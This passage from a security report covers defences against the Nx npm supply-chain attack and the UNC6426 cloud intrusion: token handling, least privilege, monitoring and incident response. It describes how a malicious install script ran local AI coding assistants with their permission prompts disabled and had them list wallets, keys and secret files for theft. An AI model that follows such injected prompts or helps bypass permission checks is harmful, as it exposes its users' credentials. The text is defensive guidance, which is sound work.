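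### Limiting what a thief can use

Google Cloud advises companies to keep tokens in an encrypted password manager or the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords, instead of plain files that an AI-assisted search could easily find. In the Nx attack, this would have protected many of the keys in configuration files, but not the GitHub token if GitHub's command-line program returned it to any script that requested it. A store that requires a fingerprint or password each time would be safer, but it would interrupt developers and break tasks that run unattended.

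Tokens that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them. The mass exposure of private repositories began about 41 hours after the first malicious release, so one-day tokens would have been useless by then. Datadog's *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) describes GitHub's plan to limit npm publishing tokens to seven days. A seven-day limit would not have prevented misuse in the first week, but any token stolen in the Nx attack would have expired before Shai-Hulud appeared in mid-September.

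A short token lifetime would not have been enough in the UNC6426 case, because someone used the stolen token on the day of the infection. Google Cloud therefore also recommends tokens that work only for specific repositories. Such a token would have let the intruder explore less of the company's GitHub account. Developers who work on many projects would need to manage more tokens and renew them more often.

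The final safeguard is to give build pipelines only the permissions they need, a principle known as least privilege. UNC6426 became an administrator because the company's pipeline could create new cloud roles. Google Cloud advises companies to let a pipeline update existing systems but not create roles, and to grant further permissions only for a limited period and with a second person's approval. Google judges that this would have blocked or considerably delayed the intruder's last step. That judgement is based on one breach, but it follows closely from how the intruder gained administrator rights. The drawback is that some software releases have to wait for an approver.

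### Filters for malicious prompts

Filters that look for hidden instructions in web pages and files would have found nothing suspicious in the Nx attack, because the script passed its prompts directly to the assistants. A product that examines every prompt, whatever its source, might well have flagged the first Nx prompt, which named wallets and private keys. To catch the last one, it would probably also have to flag prompts from developers looking for their own configuration files. CrowdStrike's catalogue advertises real-time threat detection for its prompt-monitoring product but gives no detection rates or false alarm rates.

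### What to monitor

The clearest sign of the Nx attack on a laptop was that npm, the package installer, started an AI assistant. Security software often records which program started which, so a company can set an alert for any assistant that npm starts. This should cause few false alarms, because installing a package rarely requires a language model.

Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) suggests searching such records for the options that turn off permission prompts. This search is useful after an attack but works poorly as a permanent alarm in a company that permits those options, because almost all uses are presumably legitimate. If a company has banned the options, any attempt to use them is worth investigating.

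An automatic response could have prevented much of the damage. The Nx script took the GitHub and npm tokens only after running the assistants, so software that ended the installation as soon as an assistant started would have protected both tokens. A person who had to read the alert first might have had only three or four minutes to act. On a machine without an assistant, there would have been no such alert, and the script would have taken the tokens without delay.

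Google Cloud advises companies to watch for lists of sensitive files. These are harder to judge, but a search of the whole home folder that saves its results in a temporary folder is unusual enough to check. Gemini CLI can send activity records to a central server, with or without the text of prompts. Leaving out the text protects employees' privacy, but investigators then have to infer the request from the commands that followed.

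The data stolen in the Nx attack went to public repositories in developers' GitHub accounts, outside the company's own systems, so companies need to watch for new repositories there as well as for leaked credentials. In the cloud, an alert should go off when a pipeline's account creates an administrator. Google Cloud thinks such an alert would have exposed UNC6426 immediately, but the victim company noticed the intruder only on the day of the destruction.

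### Responding to one infected laptop

If a security team learns that a developer's Mac installed a malicious version of Nx the previous day, it should disconnect the laptop to stop any further activity and preserve evidence, even though the script has already uploaded the data. The team should do the remaining work on another computer where possible. Nobody should enter a password in a new terminal window on the laptop, because the script added a command that would then shut the laptop down.

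Semgrep recommends checking npm's logs in the user's home folder to find out what ran. An entry for "node telemetry.js" shows that the malicious install script started. An entry in which npx requests the latest version of Nx suggests that the Nx Console extension installed it, which would explain an infection on a machine with no Nx projects. If the logs are missing, the team should assume the script ran.

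The team should then revoke the developer's credentials, starting with GitHub's. Changing the password is not enough, because a token works without one. Strumpflohner also advises revoking access for GitHub's command-line program. The team should next revoke the npm token, then every key in the environment variables and in any file an assistant may have listed.

The file that the script uploaded is the best evidence of what the attacker took. Strumpflohner tells victims to delete the repository or make it private, but a team should make it private and save a copy before deleting it. If GitHub has already removed the repository, the safest course is to replace every credential the developer's account could read. This is slow, and Datadog notes that companies struggle to track long-lived credentials and replace them without disrupting work.

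Replacing stolen credentials does not undo what the thief has already done with them. The team can check GitHub's security log for unfamiliar repositories and private ones that have become public. Semgrep warns that searching for "s1ngularity" repositories is not enough, because GitHub had been removing them from its search results. If a private repository was exposed, the team has to replace every secret in it. The team should also look for pipeline jobs that no employee started and cloud roles created since the infection, because an intruder like UNC6426 may already hold credentials other than the developer's.

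The team can check the assistant's logs after it has done all this. Claude Code keeps records of its sessions in the user's home folder. Semgrep gives a phrase to search for, but it comes from the wallet prompt and does not appear in the final prompt that Google Cloud reproduces, so the search could miss a machine that received the later version. A better search term is "/tmp/inventory.txt", the file where the assistant is meant to save its list, because it appears in both prompts. If the log shows that Claude refused, there may be fewer files to worry about, but the team still has to replace the tokens and keys from the environment variables.

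Before the developer uses the laptop again, the team should remove the shutdown command, clear stored copies of packages that could reinstall the malicious version, and update Nx. Strumpflohner's instructions do not include reinstalling the operating system, which is defensible for the published script because its only lasting change to the system was the shutdown command. But a team that cannot determine which version ran, or whether an attacker later regained access to the machine, has good reason to reinstall everything.
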